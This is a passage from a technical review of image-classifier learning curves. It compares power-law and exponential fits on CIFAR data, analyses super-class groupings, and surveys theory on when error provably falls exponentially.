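Zhouluo fitted no curve, so the published accuracies can be used for a test that favours neither shape. There are 14 learning curves, from seven networks on two datasets. For each one, the table gives the errors predicted at 50,000 images by a power law and an exponential, both without a floor and drawn through the errors at 10,000 and 30,000 images.

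| Network | CIFAR-10, measured | Power law | Exponential | CIFAR-100, measured | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 3 hidden layers | 45.3% | 46.0% | 43.8% | 73.6% | 73.9% | 71.4% |
| AlexNet | 23.5% | 24.3% | 20.7% | 56.8% | 59.8% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 14.4% | 14.6% | 11.8% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 31.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 13.2% | 13.5% | 10.5% | 42.5% | 43.1% | 36.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.9% | 13.8% | 10.6% | 41.4% | 42.8% | 36.0% |
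| ResNet-101 | 14.0% | 13.9% | 10.7% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 34.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.7% | 12.7% | 9.4% | 42.1% | 41.3% | 34.1% |

The power law comes closer on 13 of the 14 curves. The exception is AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where the two miss by about three points in opposite directions. For the ResNets on CIFAR-10, the power law misses by half a point on average and the exponential by three points. Some of the smaller misses are within the noise. Zhouluo reports errors of 14.4% and 13.2% for ResNet-18 on the full CIFAR-10 training set in two different experiments.

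For each of the five ResNets on CIFAR-10, an exponential with a floor can pass exactly through the errors at 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 images. At 5,000 images, this curve predicts an error about 5 to 6 points too low. A power law without a floor, drawn through the errors at 10,000 and 50,000 images, misses by at most 2.2 points, even though it has one fewer constant.

The same test on CIFAR-100 gives the opposite result. The exponential with a floor misses the ResNet errors at 5,000 images by 1 to 4 points, while the power law misses by 3 to 10 and always predicts too high an error. This is probably partly because 5,000 CIFAR-100 images are only 50 per class. The measured errors at that size are 72% to 83%, and a power law extended back to it overshoots as the real curve bends towards the 99% error of random guessing.

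The exponential also requires error floors between 35% and 39%, which would mean that no amount of additional CIFAR-100 data could get these networks much below their present error. Wrong test labels cannot explain floors that high, because Northcutt and colleagues found them on only about 6% of the images. The networks or the training recipe might impose such a limit, but the only way to test this is with more training images.

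The CIFAR-10 result also has a weakness, because Zhouluo used the same learning rate and 100 epochs at every size, so the smallest training sets got the fewest weight updates. If that raised the error at 5,000 images, it would make an exponential look more like a power law.

### Separating the floor from the exponent

Hoiem and colleagues fitted E = F + A·n^(−b) to CIFAR-100 errors, using 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 training images per class. They trained 16 networks at the smallest size, then 8, 4, 2 and 1 as the subsets grew. They enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels and started from weights already trained on ImageNet, except when testing the effect of pre-training. They chose the initial learning rate once for each curve.

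Their fitting procedure searched for b between 0.01 and 0.99, with a small penalty for moving away from 0.5. When they left one training-set size out of the fit, the prediction for that size was off by 2.4 percentage points at 25 images per class and by 0.5 to 0.9 points at the other sizes. Fixing b at 0.5 raised the average prediction error from 1.04 to 1.42 points. All the alternatives they tried were power laws or sums of two power laws.

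A curve can predict well even if F, A and b are individually wrong. The next table shows two made-up curves with quite different constants, E = 15 + 250·n^(−0.5) and E = 8.45 + 203·n^(−0.4), where n is the number of images per class and E is the error in per cent.

| Images per class | F = 15%, b = 0.5 | F = 8.45%, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 65.0% | 64.5% |
| 50 | 50.4% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 40.6% |
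| 200 | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| 400 | 27.5% | 26.9% |
| 1,600 | 21.3% | 19.1% |

Over the training-set sizes that Hoiem and colleagues measured, the two curves differ by at most 0.6 points, about the typical error of their predictions, even though one floor is nearly twice the other. A steeper exponent with a higher floor can produce nearly the same curve over that range as a shallower exponent with a lower floor, and Hoiem and colleagues found that their steepest fitted exponents tended to come with high floors. Exponents from fits with a floor, such as theirs, are therefore not directly comparable with exponents from fits without one, such as those in the Rome study.

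They suggest reporting two steadier numbers, the error at a chosen size N and the "data-reliance" there, which is

β = 2b·A·N^(−b).

Multiplying the training set by d then changes the error by roughly (1/√d − 1)·β, so four times as much data lowers it by about half of β. At 400 images per class, β is 12.5 points for the first made-up curve and 14.8 for the second, so the curves differ much less in β than in their floors. They treat 1,600 images per class, four times their largest subset, as the limit of accurate extrapolation.

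A cleaner way to handle the floor is to use data where its height is known. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) uses image sets with known true probabilities for every label. This allows the cross-entropy loss to be split exactly into the unavoidable uncertainty in the labels and the gap between the network's probabilities and the true ones. The experiments used five networks, including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, trained with default settings on 100 to 10,000 images, and on up to 45,000 for a set with ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. On that larger set, the unavoidable loss was 0.10 and the Bayes error was 4.03%.

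The avoidable part of the loss kept falling as a power law even where the total loss had levelled off. A floor can make an exponential look like a power law, but here the floor was known in advance, and the loss above it was still close to a power law. This result applies only to loss. Accuracy changed much less, rising from 92–96% at 100 images to 97–98% at the largest size in the runs of up to 10,000 images.

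### What pre-training and augmentation do to a curve

Pre-training means starting from weights that a network learned on another dataset, often ImageNet. An engineer can then fine-tune all of the weights on the new images, or train only the last layer and freeze the rest. Hoiem and colleagues found that pre-training followed by fine-tuning lowered both the error at 400 images per class and the data-reliance. On CIFAR-100, supervised training on ImageNet helped most, followed by training on ImageNet without labels and then by training on Places365, a large set of scene photographs. Networks that started from random weights did far worse.

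Lower data-reliance does not necessarily mean a shallower curve on a log-log plot. The local slope is β/(2E), where β is data-reliance and E is test error, so if pre-training halves both, the slope stays the same and the curve is lower. But Hoiem and colleagues expect that pre-training's advantage may disappear with enough data. In that case the curves would converge, and the pre-trained network's would be shallower.

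*Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* shows a clear change of slope for frozen weights. Researchers trained ResNet-50 networks to tell nine crops and weeds apart, using 90 to 90,000 images and five runs at each size. They compared random initial weights with ImageNet weights frozen everywhere but the last layer. Freezing cut the number of trainable weights from 23.5 million to 18,000. The frozen network did better on small training sets, but the curves crossed at about 9,000 images, and beyond that the network trained from scratch had the lower error. Someone planning to collect 50,000 images would therefore have chosen the worse network by comparing them at 1,000.

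Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, for example shifted or mirrored ones. On Places365, Hoiem and colleagues found that a fine-tuned network with augmentation made about as many errors as one without it that had 1.8 times as many images. The effect of such a multiplier depends on the shape of the curve. On a power law,

F + A·(1.8n)^(−b) = F + (1.8^(−b)·A)·n^(−b),

so the exponent stays the same and the part of the error above the floor shrinks by a fixed factor, about a quarter when b = 0.5. On an exponential, replacing n by 1.8n divides the halving distance by 1.8, and the line on a semi-log plot becomes steeper. Augmentation would then be worth far more on large training sets than on small ones. Hoiem and colleagues instead saw little or no change in data-reliance, which fits the power law much better. The match is not exact, because a true multiplier of 1.8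 would lower data-reliance by about a quarter at b = 0.5.

Wrong training labels can change the slope as well. When the Winnipeg group replaced 5% of the plant labels with random wrong ones, leaving the test labels alone, the error exponent dropped from 0.62 to about 0.38. Halving the error then takes about six times as much data, rather than about three times. The fit with clean labels covered only a tenfold range of n, so some of the drop could come from a new error floor that looks like a shallower slope. The test set had only 900 images, which makes the low-error end of each curve noisy.

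Hoiem and colleagues speculate that the exponent depends largely on optimisation and hyperparameters, and less on model design. The Rome group found that exponents were nearly constant across optimisers and amounts of weight decay but differed greatly between architectures, which suggests the opposite. However, the two groups used different formulas.

### Beyond the largest training sets

Geiger and colleagues note that wrong labels should eventually stop the error from falling, but that researchers do not see this plateau on various benchmarks. This is unsurprising on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18's error on the full training set is still more than 25 times the share of test labels that Northcutt and colleagues found doubtful (0.54%).

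A late switch to exponential decay would be just as hard to see. Between 30,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the error of Zhouluo's ResNet-18 fell by about 1% of its value per 1,000 images. If the curve became exponential at 50,000 images and kept that rate, the error would halve every 70,000 images. Under a power law with the same local slope of 0.39, the next halving would take about 246,000 more images.

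At 60,000 images, however, the two predictions would be 13.0% and 13.4%, a difference of about one standard error on a 10,000-image test set. At 100,000 images they would be 8.8% and 11.0%, a difference that is easy to detect, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Hestness and colleagues' ImageNet curve has the same limitation, since it stops at 62% of the training set with the error still falling.

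Novikov writes that exponential learning curves occur in machine learning, but only under strong assumptions, such as a clear gap between the classes or training examples that are chosen rather than drawn at random. The image studies used random subsets, and their curves do not show whether the classes have such a gap. If the gap is narrow, it may not affect the curve until the network has trained on far more than 50,000 images.

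## Error curves when classes are grouped into super-classes

Test error on a whole dataset combines many kinds of mistake, which may not all become rarer at the same rate. A network might stop mistaking ships for frogs after a few thousand training images but still confuse cats with dogs after fifty thousand. With a large training set, the mistakes that decline most slowly make up most of the error, so the total could look like a power law even if the easy mistakes were falling exponentially.

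Grouping classes into super-classes separates confusions between similar classes from other errors. If cats and dogs carry the same label, confusing them no longer counts as an error. Only the labels change, so a difference between two learning curves must come from the boundary that the network has to learn. Grouping also helps test whether error falls exponentially, because merging classes that look alike is one way to create the clear gap between classes that exponential decay usually needs.

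### How to build a split

Labeling CIFAR-100 by its 20 official super-classes gives a 20-way task with 2,500 training images per label instead of 500. An experimenter can also merge the super-classes further, or divide the 100 classes into equal groups at random.

CIFAR-10 has no official super-classes, but six of its classes are animals and four are vehicles. *Hierarchical Auxiliary Learning* (2019) splits the ten classes into two groups in three different ways: transport against animals, odd class numbers against even, and class numbers from 5 up against the rest. It uses the groups as an extra signal for a network learning all ten classes. Its loss curves are plotted against training epochs, so they don't show how error depends on n.

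A split that ignores meaning is not necessarily hard. Its difficulty depends on which lookalikes it separates:

| Split of CIFAR-10 | One group | Other group | Lookalikes it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning | airplane, car, ship, truck | bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse | none of the three pairs |
| Even against odd | airplane, bird, deer, frog, ship | car, cat, dog, horse, truck | deer and horse |
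| First five against last five | airplane, car, bird, cat, deer | dog, frog, horse, ship, truck | cat and dog, car and truck, deer and horse |

The even–odd split keeps cats with dogs and cars with trucks, although it looks arbitrary. There are 126 ways to divide ten classes into two groups of five, so an experimenter can choose among splits that vary widely in difficulty. The split by meaning is uneven, so a classifier that always predicted "animal" would be wrong only 40% of the time.

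Merging similar classes can greatly reduce error. Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, grouped 253 ImageNet classes into ten super-classes, such as birds, dogs and trucks. They trained an 18-layer ResNet, starting from ImageNet weights, on each set of labels. The error was 28.8% on the 253 classes and 3.5% on the ten super-classes. The grouping merged about 27% of all pairs of classes but removed about 88% of the errors. The network still confused some similar super-classes, labelling 18% of trucks as cars. The starting weights came from training on the finer labels, which probably helped with the coarse task. Both errors were measured at one training-set size, so they don't show the shape of either learning curve.

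### Error against the number of groups

Nadgir and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-100 classes into m super-classes and varied m. For each grouping, they separately fine-tuned a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Each run took 25,000 steps of 64 images, or about 32 passes over the training set.

For the groupings by meaning, they merged or split the official super-classes until they had m classes of equal size. The error followed

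E = 0.036·m^0.31 + 0.02,

which gives 17.0% for 100 classes and 11.1% for 20. For random groupings the error was roughly constant. They explain the difference by the shape of the classes. Their theory assumes that each class fills one connected region in the space of possible images, and a random group is a collection of scattered regions.

Nadgir and colleagues merged or split the official super-classes without regard to meaning, so much of the result may come simply from changing which mistakes count as errors. Suppose that merging classes only stops mistakes between them from counting. If we merge the 20 super-classes at random into five groups of four, a mistake between two super-classes still counts with probability 16/19, so the error should drop from 11.1% to about 9.4%. The same calculation applies to random groupings of the original 100 classes, starting from an error of 17.0%.

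| Groups, m | By meaning, fitted formula | By meaning, simple count | At random, simple count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 9.4% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 9.4% | 10.5% | 15.5% |
| 20 | 11.1% | 11.1% (starting value) | 16.3% |

The count comes within 1.5 points of the fitted formula without using any property of the space of images. It also gives a nearly constant error for random groupings until only about ten groups remain. The official super-classes reduce error much more than random groupings because they join classes that look alike. They merge only 4% of the pairs of CIFAR-100 classes but remove about a third of the errors, according to the fitted formula.

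### From the number of groups to the number of images

Nadgir and colleagues did not vary n on CIFAR-100, but they derived a formula linking m and n in four steps. The formula uses the effective dimension d, which is the number of independent ways in which the images vary, and the network's steepness K, which is the fastest rate at which its probabilities can change as the image changes.

1. A well-trained network gives each training image's correct label a probability near 1. A test image at distance r from the nearest training image of its class then gets at least 1 − K·r on the correct label, so the average error is at most K times the average distance.
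2. Each class has n/m training images. If a class fills a fixed volume in d dimensions, the distance between neighbouring images of the class grows as (m/n)^(1/d).
3. Between two classes, the probability of a label must drop from near 1 to near 0. With more classes in the same space, the smallest gap between them shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/d), so K must grow at least as fast as m^(1/d).
4. Setting K at this lower limit and multiplying gives an error proportional to m^(2/d)·n^(−1/d).

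The fitted exponent of 0.31 then equals 2/d, so d is 6.45. The data exponent b is 1/d, or about 0.16, which means that halving the error takes about 87 times as much data.

The fourth step is weak because it substitutes a lower bound on K into an upper bound on the error. Nadgir and colleagues say this choice gives the tightest bound, but the argument does not rule out K growing faster than m^(1/d). If K does grow faster, steepness accounts for more of the measured 0.31 and less is left for 1/d. So, on this argument, 0.16 is the largest data exponent the fit allows. They describe their d of 6.45 as close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5 for the dimension of image data, but it lies well outside that range. A dimension of 15 would mean a data exponent of 0.07.

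The second step has a problem that biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Merging five classes into one gives the new class five times as many images, but those images also fill five times the volume. The distance to the nearest image of the same class hardly changes, so the factor m^(1/d) from this step should disappear. The measured 0.31 would then come entirely from steepness, and the data exponent could be as high as 0.31.

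The fit adds more uncertainty because the exponent depends on the floor of 2%. If we take the fitted curve's values at 2 and 100 groups, the exponent in m is 0.25 and the data exponent is 0.12 with no floor. With a 4% floor, they are 0.43 and 0.21.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested the dependence on m with artificial data, where they knew d. They drew random points on a sphere, labelled each by the nearest of m reference points, and trained a small network. Curves of the form a·m^(2/d) + b matched the errors. But they fitted a and b separately to the data, so this is a fairly loose test of the exponent, and they did not vary n either.

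The measured exponents are not consistently close to 0.16. The Rome group's CIFAR-100 exponents ranged from 0.12 for a transformer to 0.37 for a ResNet. If b were 1/d and d depended only on the images, these exponents would all be the same. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* found an exponent of 0.62 for crops and weeds, which would mean that those photographs vary in only 1.6 independent ways. The paper suggests that low variety within each class helps explain the steep curve, since two soybean plants differ mostly in the number and position of their leaves. But a dimension below two is hard to believe, so the formula is probably incomplete.

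### The same assumptions can give an exponential

The power law in n also depends on how the network chooses its answer. The first step of the argument applies to a model that picks a label at random according to its probabilities, as language models often do. An image classifier normally outputs the most likely label. Nadgir and colleagues point out that such a classifier can be wrong only if the nearest training image of the correct class is farther away than roughly 1/K. They then use Markov's inequality, a general bound that is often loose, to get n^(−1/d) again.

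A direct calculation gives a much smaller error. Let p be the probability that a random training example belongs to the correct class and lies within that distance of the test image. The probability that none of n examples meets both conditions is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially with n. If K stays fixed as n grows, and p stays above some fixed positive value for every test image, these assumptions imply that test error falls exponentially.

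Test error can follow a power law only if one of those two conditions fails. If the classes touch, training images with different labels get closer together as n grows, and a network that fits them all must become steeper. If some test images are very unusual, p is tiny for them, and the network keeps misclassifying them until n is very large. Merging lookalike classes could solve the first problem, but the unusual images would remain. This is a good reason to measure the error curves of super-class splits instead of inferring them from the number of groups.

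### Removing classes instead of merging them

Ido Kanter's group at Bar-Ilan University has studied the number of labels in a different way. Meir, Tzach and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning*, kept K of CIFAR-100's classes and dropped the rest. (This K is a number of classes, not the steepness above.) They trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, and fine-tuned EfficientNet-B0, a newer design, from ImageNet weights on enlarged images. Subtracting their accuracies from 100% gives these errors:

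| Classes kept | Training images available | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 8.9% | 2.7% |
| 40 | 20,000 | 14.3% | 6.5% |
| 60 | 30,000 | 17.3% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 24.8% | 13.3% |

They describe the growth as roughly linear in the number of classes. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, whose error rose from 1.1% with three classes to 6.0% with all ten. Koresh, Halevi and colleagues later reported in *Scaling in Deep and Shallow Learning Architectures* that error on CIFAR-100 grows as a power of the number of labels, with an exponent near 1 for the deepest networks, and that the exponent changes continuously as the networks get smaller.

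These exponents are much larger than the 0.31 of Nadgir and colleagues, but the two experiments differ. Dropping classes removes images as well as labels, so n grows in proportion to m and the formula m^(2/d)·n^(−1/d) reduces to m^(1/d). With d = 6.45, going from 10 to 100 classes should multiply the error above the floor by about 1.4, but the measured error rose by a factor of 3.6 for VGG-16 and 9.5 for EfficientNet-B0.

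Counting lookalike classes predicts the error better here too. If each mistake is a confusion with one particular other class, it can happen only when that class is among the K classes kept, so the error should be proportional to K − 1. Starting from EfficientNet-B0's 13.3% error on 100 classes, this predicts 1.2%, 2.6%, 5.2% and 7.9% for 10, 20, 40 and 60 classes, close to the measured values. VGG-16's error on small tasks was much higher than predicted, probably because it had no pre-training and only 5,000 training images.

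So both sets of experiments mostly show how many confusable classes a task contains. Neither shows how fast the confusions disappear as n grows.

### Two-way splits measured at many training-set sizes

Two of the studies that varied n used merged classes, but mainly to get a simple two-way task. Valle-Pérez and Louis gave one label to the first half of each dataset's classes and the other label to the second half. On CIFAR-10 this is the hardest split in the table above, since it separates cats from dogs, cars from trucks and deer from horses. They averaged each point over eight random initialisations and training samples, except at some of the largest sizes, where they could run only one. Their roughly straight log-log lines are good evidence that a hard two-way boundary gives a power law. But they used only one split per dataset, so they did not compare different boundaries on the same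 images.

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2020), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, grouped MNIST into odd and even digits and CIFAR-10 into two sets of five classes. They used kernel methods rather than deep networks. A kernel method labels a new image by a weighted vote of the training images, using a fixed formula for how similar two images are. They averaged 400 runs and fitted a power law to the error over the last tenfold increase in training-set size. The exponents were about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, and were nearly the same for two different similarity formulas. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data.

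This study also measured the dimension d of the images from how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as n grows, and found about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. The rule b = 1/d would then give exponents of 0.07 and 0.03, well below the measured 0.4 and 0.1. Spigler and colleagues attribute such differences to smoothness, since a rule that changes gradually from image to image is easier to learn than the worst case that 1/d describes. On artificial data from an extremely smooth random function, a matching kernel's squared error fell exponentially. The task there was to predict numbers, so the result does not show that error on a split of real photographs would also fall exponentially.

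### The experiment that would settle it

No study seems to have plotted log error against n for several super-class splits of the same images. The closest published curve, from Berman and colleagues, covers all ten CIFAR-10 classes and shows loss instead of error. There is therefore little evidence on whether easier boundaries produce exponential decay in deep networks, and it could support either answer.

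The missing experiment would not take much compute, and it could follow the design of *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which trained five ResNets of 84,000 to 7.5 million weights on 500, 2,000, 8,000, 25,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-100 images. The number of images each network processed, counting repeats, ranged from 500,000 to 5 million. Every training set therefore got at least ten passes, and the smallest got up to 10,000, which helps distinguish a shortage of data from a shortage of training. But the study measured loss rather than error, and it used all 100 classes as labels instead of grouping them.

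To test whether error falls exponentially, an experimenter could train on CIFAR-10 at sizes that double from 500 to 32,000, plus the full 50,000, using the three splits in the table and three random ones. Each random subset of images should serve every split, so that only the labels differ. The networks should start from random weights, because pre-training on finer labels may already have taught them the boundary. With six splits, eight sizes and five runs at each, the experiment needs 240 training runs, not counting those needed for tuning. Hoiem and colleagues suggest that four sizes, from an eighth of the training set to all of it, may be enough for a routine learning curve, but that range is too narrow here because the formula is in doubt.

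The horizontal axis should be the total number of images. *Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier study from Kanter's group, plots error against the number of examples per label. That works well for a single task, but merging ten classes into two groups multiplies the examples per label by five. If error halved every 5,000 images on both tasks, it would seem to halve every 500 examples per label with ten classes and every 2,500 with two groups.

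An easy split into super-classes should make it simple to tell an exponential from a power law. If the error is 4% at 5,000 images and 2% at 10,000, an exponential without a floor predicts 0.03% at 40,000 images, or about three mistakes on 10,000 test images. A power law predicts 0.5%, or 50 mistakes. Wrong test labels would raise both numbers, but merging classes removes some of these errors, since a cat labeled "dog" still counts as an animal.

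If the animal–vehicle error fell along a straight line on the semi-log plot while the first-five–last-five error flattened out, the gap between groups would be the likely cause. If both curves were power laws with different exponents, the choice of split would affect the steepness but not the shape. A preliminary test could use fewer training runs and no new labels. An experimenter could train ordinary ten-class networks at each n, save their predictions, and count only the mistakes that cross a given split. One set of runs would give a curve for each of the 511 possible two-way splits, though networks trained on ten labels get more information than networks trained on two.

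## Conditions under which error provably falls exponentially

The simplest proof of exponential decay treats learning as elimination. Suppose a learner has a list of H candidate rules for labelling images. One rule is exactly right, and each of the others mislabels at least a share g of all images. The learner gets n random labelled examples and picks any rule that agrees with all of them. A wrong rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − g, and with all n with probability at most (1 − g)^n. Adding this up over the whole list gives

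P(some wrong rule still fits) ≤ H·(1 − g)^n.

If no wrong rule fits, the learner must pick the right one, and its error is zero. Error never exceeds 1, so the average test error is also at most H·(1 − g)^n. This exponential bound has fixed constants and holds for every n.

With H = 1,000,000 and g = 0.05, the bound is above 1, and so useless, until about 270 examples. It falls to 1% at about 360 examples and 0.01% at about 450. A list a thousand times longer would need only about 135 more examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of H. Making g ten times smaller would require about ten times as many examples.

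The exponential comes entirely from the gap g between the right rule and the best wrong one. Without g, the same argument gives a power law. After n examples, with 99% confidence, every rule that still fits has an error of at most ln(100·H)/n. For a million rules, this bound is 18.4/n, or 18.4% at 100 examples and 9.2% at 200. It drops below 5% at about 370 examples, and since no wrong rule has an error that low, the error must then be zero.

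### The gap in statistical mechanics

Physicists arrived at the same condition in the late 1980s. Cohn and Tesauro designed their experiments partly to test theories from Tishby's and Schwartz's groups, which predicted exponential decay if no network could have an error between zero and some positive value. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues turned this approach into exact theorems for finite lists of rules. They grouped the wrong rules by error into "error shells". If Q rules have error e, about Q·(1 − e)^n of them still fit the data after n examples. Usually most of the wrong rules have large errors and are eliminated quickly, and the few with small errors last longer.

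One of their examples is a perceptron that multiplies each of N inputs by +1 or −1, adds the results and outputs the sign. There are 2^N such rules. The best wrong ones have a single wrong weight and an error of about 0.64/√N, or 6.4% for N = 100. The simple bound treats all 2^100 rules as if they had that error, so it gives no guarantee until there are more than 1,000 examples. By counting each shell of rules with the same error separately, Haussler and colleagues proved that when N is large, any rule that still fits after about 1.448·N examples is almost certainly the right one. That is about 145 examples for N = 100.

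The gap depends on the correct rule as well as the list of candidate rules. Haussler and colleagues also studied rules on random binary inputs that output 1 only when every input in a chosen subset is 1. If the correct output is always 1, any rule that checks at least one input is wrong at least half the time, and about log₂N examples are enough to eliminate all such rules. If the correct output is always 0, the rule that checks all N inputs is wrong in only one of 2^N cases, and the error bound falls as a slow power law.

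With N = 20, the first task takes four or five examples. The second curve must also become exponential eventually, because the list is finite. But its last wrong rule has an error of about one in a million, so the error would then halve only about every 727,000 examples. Measurements up to 10,000 examples would show only the power law.

Cohn and Tesauro's exponential curves probably had a different cause, since they found no such gap. For the majority function, they suggested that training might steer networks away from near-perfect solutions, which they called an "inductive gap". Under elimination, each run should also either find the exact rule or have an error of at least g. None of their majority-XOR networks got a perfect score on its test examples, so the average error must have fallen because individual networks made fewer mistakes, not because more of them became perfect.

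### Three possible rates

The list of rules that a learner can choose from is often infinite. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, worked out which learning rates are possible for any set of rules, finite or infinite. They considered two labels and noiseless data, meaning that the set contains rules with errors as close to zero as desired. A set is learnable at rate R if one learning method satisfies

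E(n) ≤ C·R(c·n) for every n,

for every noiseless data source, where the constants C and c are positive and may depend on the source. For any set of at least three rules, exactly one of these rates is the best possible:

| Best rate | Example | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−n) | any finite list of rules | no infinite Littlestone tree |
| Linear, 1/n | all cut-off points on a number line | an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree |
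| Arbitrarily slow | all possible rules | an infinite VCL tree |

"Arbitrarily slow" means that the error can go to zero for every source, but with no guaranteed rate. However slowly a proposed bound shrinks, some source will keep the error above it at infinitely many values of n.

A Littlestone tree can be described as a game in which an opponent shows an example, chooses its label, and then picks the next example. The opponent may continue as long as, whichever labels they choose, some rule in the set agrees with all the labels so far. If the rules are cut-off points, the opponent can show 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and keep halving the interval forever. With a million rules, the game lasts at most 19 rounds, because each extra round doubles the number of different rules needed. A VCL tree is a version of the game in which the opponent shows increasingly large groups of examples, and the rules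 must be able to label each group in every possible way.

A single artificial neuron with unrestricted weights can place a cut-off at any point on a number line. A network with unrestricted weights therefore can't be guaranteed an exponential fall in error on every noiseless data source. On some source, its error will fall no faster than 1/n, although that source may look nothing like photographs.

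### Why the 1/n worst case still holds

Classical learning theory gives a 1/n worst case even for many finite lists, which seems to conflict with the exponential rate. The conflict disappears because, as Viering and Loog point out, the worst-case source may differ at each n. Suppose a learner has only one tempting wrong rule, with error g, and uses it whenever it still fits. Its average error is g·(1 − g)^n:

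| n | g = 10% | g = 1% | g = 0.1% | Worst g for this n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% | 0.90% | 0.10% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 0.37% | 0.09% | 0.37% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.00004% | 0.037% | 0.037% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.000005% | 0.0037% |

Each column with a fixed g falls exponentially. The last column falls as 1/n because the worst g is 1/(n + 1), which changes with n. Bousquet and colleagues illustrate this by drawing many exponential curves under a 1/n envelope. An engineer who collects more images from one source stays in a single column, because g stays fixed.

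### Wrong labels and missing rules

The 2020 theorem covers only noiseless data, and real image datasets contain noise. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) removes this restriction by measuring excess error, the amount by which the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule in the set. Four rates are possible. Finite sets keep the exponential rate e^(−n). Infinite sets without an infinite Littlestone tree get a rate as close to exponential as desired, but never exactly exponential. Sets with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree get a rate slightly faster than 1/√n, and all other sets have arbitrarily slow rates.

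Those results allow specially designed learning methods. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) studies the simpler method of picking the rule with the fewest training mistakes, which is closer to how engineers train networks. It finds only three rates for this method: exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow.

Random labelling mistakes therefore do not end exponential decay for a finite list, but they slow it down. Haussler and colleagues give a bound on the chance that a wrong rule makes no more training mistakes than the best rule:

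(1 − u + √(u² − v²))^n,

where u is the share of images on which the two rules disagree, and v is the difference between their errors. Take the million rules again, with every wrong rule disagreeing with the right one on 5% of images. If 5% of the labels are flipped at random, v is 4.5%, and the learner needs about 640 examples instead of 360 to push the bound below 1%. With 20% flipped, it needs about 1,800.

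The learning curve can also change shape when the correct rule is not among the candidates. Haussler and colleagues removed the correct perceptron, and those closest to it, from the set of ±1 perceptrons. Their bound still dropped suddenly at some point when the best remaining perceptron had an error below about 1.2%, but it declined smoothly when that error was higher.

### Networks with finite-precision weights

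A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a network of fixed size can compute only finitely many rules. If one of them is exactly right, and training always finds a rule that fits every example, the elimination proof applies and the error must eventually fall exponentially.

But the exponential fall could begin very late. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. At 32 bits each, ln H is about 240 million, so even with g = 0.05 the bound is useless until the training set reaches about 4.8 billion images, almost 100,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's. The true g is probably far smaller than 0.05, because changing the last bit of one weight might change the label of only one image in a billion. At that g, the final halving distance would be about 690 million images.

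The bound is too loose to show when the exponential phase begins, so the measured errors are a better test. Once elimination takes over, almost every run should find the exact rule and err only on wrongly labelled test images, roughly 0.5% of CIFAR-10. Zhouluo's ResNets still had errors of 13% to 14% when trained on the full training set, so they were far from that phase.

The theorem also assumes that the network stays the same size. Hestness and colleagues found that the size of the best ImageNet network grew roughly as n^0.57, where n is the number of training examples, so the list of rules grew too. A longer list can include wrong rules that are more nearly right, which shrinks the gap in error between the right rule and the best wrong one.

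*Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (Nakkiran, 2021) describes a single learning algorithm that achieves, for every data source, the best possible rate among all algorithms within a given running time, while running only slightly slower than they do. Nakkiran says the algorithm is not at all practical, which shows how little a long-run rate can mean in practice. To forecast the error at 50,000 or 500,000 images, we need the constants as well as the rate.

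### Margin conditions

Exponential decay can also come from clear labels, even when the set of rules is infinite. Code the two classes as +1 and −1, and let η(x) be the average label for image x. If 90% of people would label the image +1, η is 0.8, and if they are evenly split, η is 0. A margin condition limits how many images have η close to zero. There are two common versions:

- The low-noise condition: P(|η| ≤ δ) ≤ C·δ^q for every δ above zero. A larger q means fewer nearly undecided images.
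- The hard margin condition: for some fixed δ above zero, |η| is greater than δ for every image, apart from a set with probability zero.

A hard margin helps because a classifier only has to get the sign of η right. If |η| is always above 0.5, an estimate that is off by 0.4 still gives the correct label.

A simple method shows how this produces an exponential. It divides the space of images into cells small enough that η hardly changes within each one, then labels each cell by a majority vote of its training images. If k training images fall in a cell where |η| is at least 0.5, the vote is wrong with probability at most e^(−k/8), which is 0.2% for 50 images and 0.0004% for 100. The cells can stay the same size as n grows, so k grows in proportion to n and the error falls exponentially. If some images have η arbitrarily close to zero, the cells must keep shrinking to separate them, which usually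 leads to a power law.

Spigler and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 35 independent directions. Cutting each direction in half makes 2^35, or about 34 billion, cells, so almost all of them would be empty with 50,000 training images.

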